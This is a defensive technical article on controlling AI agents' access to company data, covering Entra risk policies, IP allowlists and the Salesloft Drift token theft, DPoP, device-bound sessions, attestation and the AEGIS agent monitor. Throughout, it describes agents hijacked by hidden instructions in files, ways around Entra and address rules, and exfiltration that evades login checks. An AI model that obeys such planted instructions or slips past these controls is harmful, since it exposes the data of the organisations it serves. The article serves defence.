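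1. At six in the morning the agent starts work. It presents credentials managed through its blueprint and obtains an intermediate token. Conditional Access doesn't apply to this exchange, but the intermediate token can't open the company's data.
2. The agent asks Entra for a token with SharePoint as the audience. Entra finds that the policy covers this agent and this resource, then looks up the agent's risk. There is none on record, so the condition isn't met and Entra issues the token, which by default lasts an hour.
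3. One of the sales files contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and tries to open payroll and legal records. The payroll and legal systems refuse, because the agent has no permission there.
4. ID Protection later registers the failed attempts and the unfamiliar resources. An analyst looks at the log, confirms that the agent is compromised and thereby sets its risk to high.
5. The agent asks for another SharePoint token. This time the risk condition is met, and Entra refuses. The refusal appears in the sign-in log for program accounts.
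6. The agent may still have the token from step 2. Since agent risk isn't among the events Entra passes on to services, SharePoint may go on accepting that token until it expires.

The policy worked as designed, but only after the agent had spent some time reading files under hostile instructions, and an analyst had to decide the case. Without an analyst watching, the outcome would have depended on whether the signals alone produced a high score. If the hidden instructions had asked only for the sales files, step 4 might never have happened.

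The research project behind the March notes is testing a way to deal with step 6. A small program beside each agent checks every incoming request against the latest risk level. According to the notes, this should cut off existing sessions within 30 to 60 seconds. The prototype uses simulated risk scores, so it tests how quickly a block takes effect, not how well anyone can detect a bad agent.

A second policy would reduce the damage a rogue agent can do by blocking all agent identities except those the company has approved, either by name or by a label such as "Finance". A new agent then gets no access until someone reviews it. This matters because one setting allows any employee to create a blueprint, and Conditional Access doesn't apply when a blueprint creates an agent. The labels can also keep one agent from calling another, since the caller needs a token with the other agent as its audience.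 In the example, however, the daily-report agent would have been on the approved list.

### Ways around Entra

Conditional Access protects only resources that rely on Entra for sign-in. If an agent reaches a database with an API key, a fixed secret that the database itself accepts, it doesn't request a token from Entra and no policy applies. This is true even if strict policies govern the same agent's access to SharePoint. Companies that use Entra's "security defaults", a basic set of protections, don't get Conditional Access policies for agents.

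An outsider may not need a token. Microsoft warns that some agents can be reached at a public address without signing in. Anyone who finds such an agent can ask it questions, and the agent will use its own permissions to look up the answers. Entra then receives a valid request from the right agent, on its usual infrastructure, and has no record of the person who prompted it.

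## Network address restrictions: the Salesloft Drift theft and vendor-hosted agents

A database that accepts an API key without involving Entra can still refuse requests from any address that is not on its allowlist. In August 2025 such a rule stopped a thief who had stolen the tokens of an AI chat agent, while other companies lost customer records to the same thief. The rule protects a company much less if its agent runs on a vendor's shared servers, because the vendor's other customers send requests from the same addresses.

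### Address rules for accounts and tokens

An administrator can attach an allowlist to a token, an account, an application or an organisation. The service checks the source address against the list, either once at login or on each request.

Salesforce, whose software stores customer records and support tickets for many companies, lets an administrator list address ranges in a user's profile and then refuses that user's logins from any other address. A separate setting applies the same check to every request. An older edition of Salesforce's *Connected App IP Relaxation and Continuous IP Enforcement* lists that setting as off by default. Checking addresses only at login leaves the same gap as a device check made only at sign-in.

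Connected apps are outside programs with permission to use a customer's Salesforce data. An administrator can restrict a connected app to the user's address ranges, waive that restriction, or waive it only when the app exchanges a refresh token for a new access token. Arovy's *What should I do if I have Strict IP Restrictions?* recommends waiving it for refresh tokens. Arovy's product synchronises with Salesforce from Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers that use a wide range of addresses, so a strict rule breaks the connection. The waiver fixes this, but a thief with a copy of the refresh token could then also exchange it from any address.

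### Source conditions in the cloud

AWS customers can write the same kind of rule into an access policy using either of two conditions. *aws:SourceIp* compares the caller's public address with a range. *aws:SourceVpc* names a virtual private cloud and is met only if the request left that network through a private connection to the AWS service. Like Microsoft's compliant-network condition, *aws:SourceVpc* tests the route a request took. An internal address would be a poor test because thousands of unrelated private networks use the same ones, such as 10.0.0.5.

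These rules can block legitimate work when one cloud service calls another on a customer's behalf. Suppose an analyst in the office uses Athena, an AWS query service, to search files in S3, the AWS storage service. The analyst's request reaches Athena from the office address. Athena then requests the files from S3 with the analyst's permissions, but from Amazon's machines. If the policy denies every request from outside the office, S3 rejects Athena's request and the search fails.

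AWS provides another condition, *aws:ViaAWSService*, which identifies requests that one of its services makes with a customer's permissions. The administrator can use it to exempt Athena's request from the address rule, but the analyst's own request to Athena then needs an address rule too. If the rule covers only S3, a thief with the analyst's key can call Athena from anywhere and have it fetch the files.

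An agent on a vendor's servers creates the same mismatch. AWS can mark requests from its own services, but a company whose agent runs at an outside vendor can usually identify the agent's requests only by the vendor's address.

### How the thief got the Drift tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connected to those companies' other systems, most often Salesforce, and held OAuth tokens for the connections.

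Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft doesn't explain in its summaries how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

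In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group report that the thief, whom the group tracks as UNC6395, used those tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief counted the records in each company's Salesforce system, exported large amounts of data and searched it for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose. If someone had pasted a long-lived AWS key into a support ticket, the thief could use it from any computer unless the key's owner had added a condition such as *aws:SourceIp*.

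Cloudflare (2025), one of the companies affected, published the most detailed timeline. At 22:14 UTC on 12 August the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from an AWS address and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days the thief studied the structure of the support cases and looked up Salesforce's limits on API use. On 17 August the thief switched to an address at DigitalOcean, another hosting company, and started a bulk export at 11:11:56. The export copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and the thief then deleted the job to hide it.

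A network address rule could have refused the first login on 12 August. A check on unusual behaviour would have had several days of odd queries to examine, but nobody could realistically have intervened once the export began.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, two days after the last theft Google recorded. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not indicate that tokens had been stolen. On 23 August, Cloudflare learned that it was affected, and Google published its warning on 26 August.

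Salesloft's first notice also told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. But by 28 August Google had found that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

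### How many companies, and what they lost

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Later accounts often omit "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, describes the business applications of more than 700 entities as compromised. Okta, which sells identity software, was targeted but lost nothing, so there were more targets than victims. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were caught up in the attacks, including more than 20 cybersecurity vendors.

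Most of the disclosed losses were business records. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists mainly business contacts, internal sales account records and basic data on support cases. At Zscaler, a network security company, the thief obtained names, work email addresses, phone numbers, licensing details and text from some support cases, according to Curry's *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (2025). Support cases were the most dangerous data to lose because customers sometimes paste credentials into them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

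### Why the thief failed at Okta

Okta used Drift too, and the thief had one of its tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company searched its logs after the news broke and found attempts to use the token on its Salesforce system. The attempts failed because they came from an address Okta hadn't authorised. Okta calls this address restriction the most important control in preventing a breach.

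The evidence for this comes from the logs of Okta, which sells security products, but other sources support the mechanism. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the thief used. Eighteen were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, one belonged to DigitalOcean, and one belonged to AWS. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a published set of addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. A rule that admitted only those published addresses would therefore have refused all 20.

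Zscaler, however, had data stolen. It had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active and planned to retire it at the end of August. A week after the thefts ended, Salesforce warned Zscaler that unauthorised addresses had been using the token. The source addresses revealed the intrusion, but too late to prevent the theft. CyberScoop reports that Zscaler became convinced of the need to limit which addresses can make API queries and to replace tokens more often.

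Cloudflare now also recommends address restrictions, but does not say whether it had any on its Drift connection. If it did, they did not block the AWS and DigitalOcean addresses that the thief logged in from.

To block the attack, Okta had to set up address restrictions for both users and APIs in advance. It also gave employees a VPN with private exit addresses so that their logins would come from known addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing and investigation. Many online services don't offer them, but Okta notes that Salesforce allowed customers to restrict a connected app to its declared addresses, and that Drift had declared its addresses before the attack. Okta says the same controls protected it that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier.

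An address rule protects only the service that applies it. Elastic, a search software company, found its Salesforce system untouched but one email account exposed through Drift Email. Even if a company's Salesforce rule worked correctly, an attacker with Drift's token could still steal its email if the mail service accepted that token from any address.

### Narrow lists, wide lists and the vendor's own servers

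How well the rule works also depends on how many addresses it allows. Drift ran on AWS, so a customer who found Drift's published address list too much trouble to maintain might have allowed all AWS addresses. That would have kept the connection working but also let in the thief, who had a server at AWS too. The table shows how each rule affects someone using a valid Drift token.

| Where the token is used | Rule admits only Drift's published addresses | Rule admits all of AWS |
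|---|---|---|
| Drift's own servers, in normal use | Admitted | Admitted |
| A Tor exit | Refused | Refused |
| A DigitalOcean server | Refused | Refused |
| The thief's own AWS server | Refused | Admitted |
| Drift's own servers, under the thief's control | Admitted | Admitted |

The scenario in the last row was a real possibility, because the intruder had already been inside Drift's AWS environment, and a query sent from there through Drift's normal exit would have looked like ordinary Drift traffic. Nothing published suggests that the thief tried this. Bradbury saw only a "short burst of attempts" at Okta and suspects that a single script ran against all the companies and moved on. Okta's rule stopped an attacker who made little effort to get past it, and a more patient one might have succeeded.

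Salesforce has since made vendors do part of this work. Its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave partners whose apps are in use in more than two customers' live systems until 11 May 2026 to list the addresses from which their apps will exchange refresh tokens. Salesforce rejects exchanges from any other address, and partners that don't comply risk suspension. Docusign (2026), which makes document-signing software, was still rolling out the change to its Salesforce products in early August.

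An app can list at most 256 addresses, so a vendor can't list every AWS address. Salesforce also requires apps to replace their refresh token each time they use it and cancels tokens left idle for 30 days. Zscaler's unused token might have expired under the idle limit, depending on when Drift last refreshed it.

The new list governs only the exchange of refresh tokens. A thief who steals an access token doesn't need to make that exchange until the token expires. The list would probably still have helped in the Drift case, since the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on four separate days and would likely have needed fresh tokens. Salesforce also tells partners not to turn the list on for apps that complete their login on the user's computer, as many desktop programs do, so an agent installed on a laptop may not be covered.

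### Allowing a hosted agent's addresses

Restricting access to Drift's published addresses was enough to block the thief, who connected from elsewhere. With a hosted agent, however, anyone can become the vendor's customer and send requests from the vendor's addresses.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can call outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. For example, a company can set up an MCP server in front of its database, and Claude sends requests to that server. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists the fixed addresses these calls come from. Anthropic tells customers of Claude Tag, a product in beta, to add its range to the allowlist of any data warehouse, internal API or GitHub organisation that restricts access by address. The range, 160.79.104.0/21, contains 2,048 addresses.

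Suppose a retailer has an MCP server for its stock records. The server requires a bearer token, and the retailer's firewall admits only traffic from Anthropic's IP address range.

1. A buyer at the retailer asks Claude how many coats are left. Claude decides to query the stock records.
2. Anthropic's service sends the query with the retailer's token. The query leaves from an address in the published range.
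3. The firewall finds the address on its list and lets the query through. The MCP server accepts the token and returns the number.
4. A stranger with no connection to the retailer has stolen a copy of the token. The stranger opens an Anthropic account, enters the retailer's MCP server as a connector and supplies the token.
5. The stranger asks Claude for the entire stock database. Anthropic's service sends this query too, from an address in the same range.
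6. The firewall finds the address on its list and lets the query through. The token is valid, so the MCP server returns the data.

Anthropic knows that the two queries belong to different accounts, but the source address doesn't show this, and the firewall allows Anthropic's service as a whole. To keep the stranger out, the retailer needs something in the request that identifies its own Anthropic account, which a bearer token doesn't do.

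The retailer's rule still has some value because it reduces the possible sources of a connection from the whole Internet to the customers of one popular service. If the stranger used Tor or a rented server to run the script that was used against Okta, the firewall would block the connection. To go through Claude, the stranger has to open an account and leave a record with a company that may notice and close the account.

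The retailer is more exposed if it decides that the address rule makes a token unnecessary, because other features may use the same addresses as the connectors. Anthropic's *IP 地址*, the Chinese edition of the address list, explains that when customers use Claude through AWS, connector calls, web searches and web page retrievals all leave from Anthropic's published ranges. A stranger might then reach an internal page that has no login by asking Claude to open it. Qoder, which offers cloud-hosted agents, prevents this by keeping the addresses for its tool calls separate from those its agents' sandboxes (the isolated environments where they run code) use to reach the public Internet. Qoder's customers still share the same pool of addresses for their tool calls, however.

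According to the Chinese page, customers who reach Claude through AWS send their requests to AWS addresses, but Claude's tool calls come from Anthropic's addresses. An administrator could easily assume that the tool calls also come from AWS and allow AWS addresses instead, which would block the agent and admit anyone with a server on AWS.

An organisation on GitHub can use an allowlist of network addresses to limit access to its private code, and the list applies to its developers' credentials as well as to agents. If the organisation adds a vendor's address range to let one agent in, a thief with a developer's stolen token can also pass the address check by getting the vendor's service to send the token.

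GitHub's Copilot coding agent also works on vendor-hosted machines. It runs in GitHub Actions, which runs customers' programs on temporary computers called runners. GitHub publishes the runners' addresses but advises against using them as an allowlist for internal systems because there are so many ranges. Other customers can run their own code on those runners, so a stranger could send a request from an allowed address without having to persuade an AI model to send it. OpenAI also publishes address lists for ChatGPT, and a company that allows those addresses admits requests made for other people's ChatGPT accounts.

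### Dedicated addresses

The simplest remedy is for the vendor to give a customer its own addresses. GitHub, for instance, sells larger runners with a fixed address range for each customer. If the retailer's agent had its own address, the firewall would refuse the stranger's query in step 5, which would come from the shared range.

A dedicated address identifies only the retailer's account. If the retailer runs a stock agent and a marketing agent through the same address, the firewall can't distinguish them, and either could use the other's token. A thief who takes over an employee's account with the vendor can also send requests from the approved address. The retailer has to remove the rule when it cancels the service, because the vendor may later assign the address to another customer.

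### Private connections

With a private connection, the company's server doesn't need a public address. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes one design, in which the company runs a small gateway inside its own network that opens an encrypted connection out to Anthropic. Claude's requests travel back along that connection to the MCP server. The firewall doesn't have to admit connections from outside, so the company can leave Anthropic's addresses off its allowlist.

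If Anthropic keeps each customer's tunnel separate, the tunnels would prevent both a thief using Tor and a stranger with an Anthropic account from reaching the server, so a stolen token would be of little use to them. Anthropic offers the tunnels to companies on its Enterprise plan, whose staff then use the connected servers like any other connector.

The company still has to decide which staff may use each server. Every request reaches the MCP server through the same gateway, whether it came from the finance director or an intern, so the server needs a login or token that identifies the person. Without one, a thief who steals the intern's Claude login may get whatever the server offers. The company also depends on Anthropic to send each request down the right tunnel, and on Cloudflare for the underlying network. Anthropic labels the tunnels a research preview and does not guarantee their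 availability.

### Self-hosted runners

A company can instead run the agent's tools on its own machines. GitHub has long offered self-hosted runners, where GitHub assigns the work and the customer's computer carries it out. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced a similar arrangement called self-hosted sandboxes. A request to the stock database then comes from the retailer's own address, and the firewall can refuse all others, including Anthropic's.

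Only the tools move to a machine that the retailer controls. According to The Decoder, Anthropic keeps the agent loop, which manages the model's context and coordinates its work, on its own servers. The decision to send a query therefore still comes from outside the retailer's network. If the model follows hidden instructions in a supplier's message, the query will leave from an address that the retailer trusts more than it trusted Anthropic's.

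A runner on the office network may also be able to connect to the payroll server and the printers, while an agent in Anthropic's cloud can reach only what the retailer has exposed to it. GitHub warns of a related danger with public projects. If a project tests proposed changes on a self-hosted runner, a stranger can run code inside the customer's network by proposing a change. Companies can reduce the danger by putting the runner on its own small network and letting it connect only to a short list of destinations.

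According to Anthropic's announcement, Vercel, one of the companies that can host the sandboxes, keeps credentials outside them. Its firewall adds the credentials to each request as it leaves the sandbox. An agent that has followed hostile instructions therefore can't copy the credentials, but it can still send harmful requests to permitted destinations, and the firewall will add the credentials to those too.

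### Signed requests

The last remedy puts the proof of origin in the request itself instead of relying on the source address. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, uses a pair of keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the matching public key.

1. Before sending a request, the vendor's software selects the parts it will vouch for. These might be the method (whether the request reads or changes data), the web address and a digest of the contents, which is a short code that changes if the contents do.
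2. It combines these parts with the time and the name of the key, and signs the result with the private key.
3. It sends the request with the signature and a list of the signed parts.
4. The receiving server reconstructs the same text from the request that arrived and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. The check fails if someone has altered a signed part or used a different private key.

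ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, signs its web requests this way and names chatgpt.com as the signer. A website can therefore recognise the agent even if OpenAI changes the agent's network addresses, and an impostor can't pass as the agent just by copying its name into a request.

For the retailer, however, a signature that identifies only the vendor has the same weakness as the vendor's address. The stranger's query in step 5 would carry a genuine signature because the vendor's service sent it. To distinguish that query from the retailer's own, the signature would also have to identify the customer. The vendor could use a separate key for each customer, or include an account number among the signed parts, which the retailer's server would have to check against the retailer's own number. The standard allows both methods, but the vendor has to build them.

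A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If the vendor signs the name of the website but not the path and contents, someone who intercepts a signed request could attach the signature to a different request to the same site. They could also resend the original unchanged. The sender can limit resending with an expiry time and a single-use number, but the receiving server must record the numbers it has accepted.

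The protection also depends on where the vendor keeps its private key. An intruder who broke into the vendor's servers, which is roughly how Drift lost its customers' tokens, could copy a key stored in a file next to the tokens and sign requests from anywhere. If the key were locked inside hardware, the intruder couldn't copy it, but might still be able to make the vendor's server sign requests.

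## Tokens tied to one machine, and attestation of the software running there

A signed request identifies to the server the vendor that sent it. A sender-constrained token is tied to one client's private key by the same kind of signature, so a thief who copied such a token from Drift's servers would also have needed the key. An agent that has followed hidden instructions doesn't need to steal anything, because the software that sends its requests can already use the key.

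### How DPoP binds a token to a key

For OAuth tokens, the usual method that works without special network connections is DPoP. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449, sets out the rules. Suppose the human resources employee's laptop runs an agent that reads staff records, and the company has switched from bearer tokens to DPoP.

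1. The client, which is the program that sends the agent's requests, creates a key pair. It keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that won't export it.
2. The client asks the authorisation server for an access token and attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The authorisation server checks the signature and issues a token tied to that public key, usually by writing a hash of the key (a short fingerprint) into the token.
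4. To open a staff record, the client sends the token with a new proof. This proof gives the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
5. The database server checks the signature and confirms that the key in the proof is the one the token names. It then compares the method, address and token hash with the request it received, and rejects a proof that is too old.

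Fett and colleagues recommend accepting a proof for only seconds or minutes. A server can also store each proof's unique number and reject repeats, although they concede that this is hard when several servers share one address but no record of used numbers.

The client writes the time into the proof itself, so whoever controls the client can sign proofs with future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs a stock of proofs at work and takes them to another computer, outside the bank's controls. An agent that can run code with access to the key could likewise sign proofs in advance for an outsider. These proofs can be used until the token expires, unless the server requires each proof to contain an unpredictable value that it has recently sent the client.

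The protection also depends on the server that holds the data. A server that understands only bearer tokens will probably accept a DPoP token without a proof. This makes a gradual changeover easier, but a company that upgrades its authorisation server and not its staff database gains no protection if someone steals an access token for that database.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the request's method and address, but not the query string at the end of the address, the body or the other headers. A proof for reading ten staff records could therefore match a request for ten thousand, if the number appears only in the query string.

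The omission matters more for tool calls. Under MCP, a client typically sends them all as POST requests to one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The proof therefore doesn't distinguish a request to look up one holiday balance from a request to export every salary. Someone who controls a relay that decrypts the traffic could change the arguments without invalidating the proof.

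Fett and colleagues left the request body out to keep the method simple, and they rely on ordinary encryption to protect it in transit. The standard allows extra fields, so a company could add a digest of the body if both ends supported it. The digest would show that the client had sent those exact arguments, but not that anyone at the company had wanted it to send them.

### Certificates and browser sessions

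Certificate-bound tokens put the proof in the connection instead. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) describes the method. The client presents a certificate while opening an encrypted connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorisation server ties the token to a hash of that certificate. The server with the data checks the hash against the certificate the client presents to it, and rejects the request if they don't match. Because the proof applies to the whole connection, it also protects the tool arguments sent over it, at least until the encryption ends.

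This takes more work to set up. A server must request the certificate before it receives any token, so operators tend to require certificates for everything on a host or move the protected services to a separate address. Browsers also handle client certificates awkwardly. The method suits programs that run on servers, which include many agents. The protection can also fail silently, because the standard lets the authorisation server issue an ordinary token instead of an error when a client registered for bound tokens connects without a certificate.

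Browser sessions need another approach, because a website usually recognises a signed-in visitor by a cookie, which is a bearer token. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) pairs DPoP, which protects OAuth tokens, with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which protect cookies. Under DBSC, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security hardware when the user signs in. The website then issues cookies that expire quickly and renews them only if the browser proves that it has the key. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but can't renew it.

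DBSC is the only one of the three methods with any public deployment figures. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced its release in Chrome 146 on Windows in April, though Google's notice to developers, Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives version 145. By the end of May, Google had turned it on by default for Workspace and personal accounts, and administrators could not turn it off, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" from an earlier version but give no number.

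Other websites have to build their own support. Report URI, a security monitoring service, began offering DBSC at every login on 1 September and believes it is one of the first to do so outside Google. Helme (2026) reports in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that three weeks later, 67.7% of Report URI's active sessions had a device key. Helme cautions that the service's users are mostly security professionals and developers, so an ordinary website might see a different share. Chrome on macOS was still getting the feature in stages.

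A deployment can also lose its protection without anyone noticing. Two of the faults described in Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* turned a device-bound session back into a bearer session while everything appeared to work.

| Method | When the client uses its key | What the proof covers | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | At every request | Method, address, time and token | Published standard, no known public count |
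| Certificate-bound token | When it opens a connection | Everything sent over that connection | Published standard, no known public count |
| Device-bound browser session | When it renews a cookie | The renewal only | Default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and in early use elsewhere |

If an employee signs in to a sales application that supports DBSC and hands the session to an agent on a vendor's server, the agent will lose access when the current cookie expires, because the key stays on the employee's laptop. DBSC would not affect an agent that controls the employee's own browser. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft standard, acknowledges that any program running as the user can probably still obtain signatures. The draft also offers websites no guarantee about which device holds the key or what state that device is in. DBSC doesn't apply to an agent that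 reads Gmail through the API with an OAuth token, because that agent isn't using a browser cookie.

### A stolen token and a willing signer

Suppose the staff database now requires DPoP, and the laptop's security hardware holds the private key. A thief finds the agent's token in a log file and tries it from a rented server abroad.

The thief first sends the token alone. This would have worked with a bearer token, but the database refuses because there is no proof. The thief then creates a new key pair and uses it to sign a proof. The signature is valid, but the database refuses again because the key isn't the one the token is bound to. If the log also contained an old proof, that would fail too, because it fits only one method and address and is now out of date.

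Now suppose no one has stolen the token, but the agent reads a job application with hidden instructions to collect everyone's salary, and it calls the staff records tool. The client adds the token and signs a new proof, as it does for every call, so the agent neither sees nor needs the private key. The database returns the records because the signature comes from the right key, the method and address match, and the proof is seconds old.

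An outsider who controls the agent may not need to send requests from the laptop. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the client can have it produce proofs for as long as it is online, then use them from another computer. DPoP ties a token to a key but doesn't check where a request came from. A network check could refuse those requests, so a company has reason to keep its address rules after adopting DPoP. In a browser, hostile code may also be able to start a new login in the background and bind the resulting token to the attacker's own key. That token would keep working after the laptop goes offline.

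Credentials limited to a single task would at least reduce what a hijacked agent could request.

### Measuring the software before issuing a certificate

DPoP also doesn't show what software is using the key. The client chooses the key pair, and the server can't determine from a proof whether the key is stored in secure hardware or an ordinary file.

A workload is a running program, and a workload identity is an identity that belongs to the program and not to a person. It often takes the form of a certificate that expires within hours or less. Attestation can give the issuer a reason to trust the program before signing that certificate. With the right hardware, it might work as follows:

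1. The agent's software starts in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's own operating system can't read or change. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and data loaded there.
2. The software creates a key pair inside the protected area. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and a random number from the verifier, the service that will judge the evidence.
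3. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer, checks that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
4. If everything matches, the issuer signs a short-lived certificate for the public key. It can require a new report before each renewal.

The method uses common hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) points out that phones use such hardware to protect cryptographic keys and that cloud providers sell it as "confidential computing". The strength of the evidence depends on the particular hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and the chip maker's security, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. The standards are partly finished. According to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*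 (2026), the general architecture dates from 2023 and a standard token for attestation claims from 2025, but the formats for reporting a verifier's conclusions were still drafts in May 2026.

If the issuer skips the measurement, the certificate identifies the program without showing that it is intact. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that under SPIFFE, a common system of workload identities, an agent can present a correctly issued certificate while it runs a compromised model on a machine someone has tampered with.

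### One certificate per agent in Agyn

Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, controls their access with certificates alone (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026, *Agyn*). When a message arrives, Agyn's control software starts a separate instance of the agent for that user and task and obtains a new certificate for it. The internal network checks the certificate while the connection is opening, before any application code runs, and a gateway passes the agent's identity on to the services behind it. Each agent can reach only the services that its policy lists.

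By default, Agyn stops the instance and deletes its identity after five minutes without activity. A thief who had copied the certificate and its key would have little time to use them. A shared, long-lived API key would have no such limit, and services couldn't use it to identify which agent was calling.

Agyn also keeps passwords and other secrets away from the agent. If a tool needs a database password, Agyn puts the password in the tool's container (a separate environment with its own files), not the agent's. As with the credentials that Vercel's firewall adds, hidden instructions can't expose the password but can still lead the agent to request a harmful query.

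Some of an agent's state outlives its certificate. Agyn preserves the workspace files and conversation history and attaches them to the next instance so that the agent can resume where it stopped. If an attacker has put a hostile note in the workspace, the next instance may read it despite having a new certificate.

Benkovich and Valkov do not describe any measurement of the agent's software. The certificate shows that Agyn's control software started this instance, so a service that relies on the certificate is trusting that software. They also do not test the platform against attacks. Their evaluation is a table in which their own company compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms, and the table uses the same symbol for partial and unknown support. They list tighter network policies, firm spending limits and wider coverage of the permission system as unfinished work.

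### What a measurement shows about a model

Several proposals extend attestation from the machine to the parts of the agent. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the model, any fine-tuned additions to it, the agent's code and its policy. When the agent finishes a task, Omega adds measurements of the user's input and the result, then returns the signed report with the answer. To save time, it measures only what is new since the previous step.

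*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with values recorded at setup. It does this just before the model runs, and blocks the agent if anything differs. So far the check is a simulation inside a single program, with no signed reports, and it doesn't cover the program files, the container or the host machine. The system also doesn't check agents in another office or organisation that later receive the request.

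Checks like these could expose an intruder who broke into a vendor's server and replaced the model, altered a tool or added a line to the system prompt. Device and network checks would detect none of these changes.

Attestation would not detect the hidden instructions in the job application. The agent reads the application as input, which leaves the hashes of the model, code and system prompt unchanged. Someone who approves the code of a conventional payroll program knows a good deal about what it will do, because the code sets out which operations it can carry out and when. A language model agent with tools, running from the same approved files, may summarise a document or send it to a stranger, depending on what the document contains.

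Omega's measurement of the input lets an investigator establish afterwards exactly which text the agent received. It is much less useful for deciding in advance. A verifier can keep a list of approved models, but every new job application has a hash that nobody has seen before, and the hash doesn't reveal whether the text contains an instruction.

Evidence about a model's output has a similar limit. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that particular code is running from a technique called SVIP, which aims to prove that a particular model produced a particular output. If the approved model wrote the request for everyone's salary, SVIP would confirm where the request came from, but not whether it should be granted.

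### Attesting actions on a research cluster

*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system meant to solve this problem by collecting signed evidence of what an agent does and comparing it with what the agent's task allows. AEGIS doesn't measure the model or the agent's code. Researchers at Texas Tech University and Nvidia designed it for high-performance computing, where many scientists share one cluster of powerful machines.

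An agent on such a cluster usually runs under a scientist's account. If the scientist belongs to three projects, the agent can read all three projects' data, even when its task concerns only one. The researchers assume an attacker who can plant text where the agent will read it. The attacker might hide instructions in a shared data file, leave them in a temporary folder on a machine that the agent's job also uses, or compromise a tool that the agent calls. In a fourth attack, one hijacked agent leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out. The attacker has no administrator rights and hasn't compromised the job scheduler, the verifier or the model's provider.

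Login checks don't stop any of this, because a hijacked agent is still correctly authenticated. Its traffic to the model's provider is encrypted and permitted, so stolen data can leave that way without looking unusual.

For an agent that analyses genetic data, AEGIS would work like this:

1. Before the job starts, a profile sets out which folders, tools and network destinations the agent may use, how much data it may move, how long it may run and which projects it must keep apart. A person can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number.
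2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its network connections and the amount of data it reads and writes.
3. Every second, by default, software on the machine signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, and raises an alert if one reads a file soon after another has written to it, unless the profile allows them to share data.
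5. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts it off from shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The researchers ran each of the four attacks three times on one 256-core machine, and AEGIS detected all of them. The median detection delay was about half a second, largely because AEGIS reported once a second and the researchers started each attack halfway through an interval. With reports every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds.

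The median amount of data each attack sent out before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes. That is a negligible part of a genetic dataset, but many API keys would fit in it. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In stress tests, the monitor made opening files take 24% longer and reading them 28% longer. The researchers treat these slowdowns as upper limits, since real jobs do more than open and read files.

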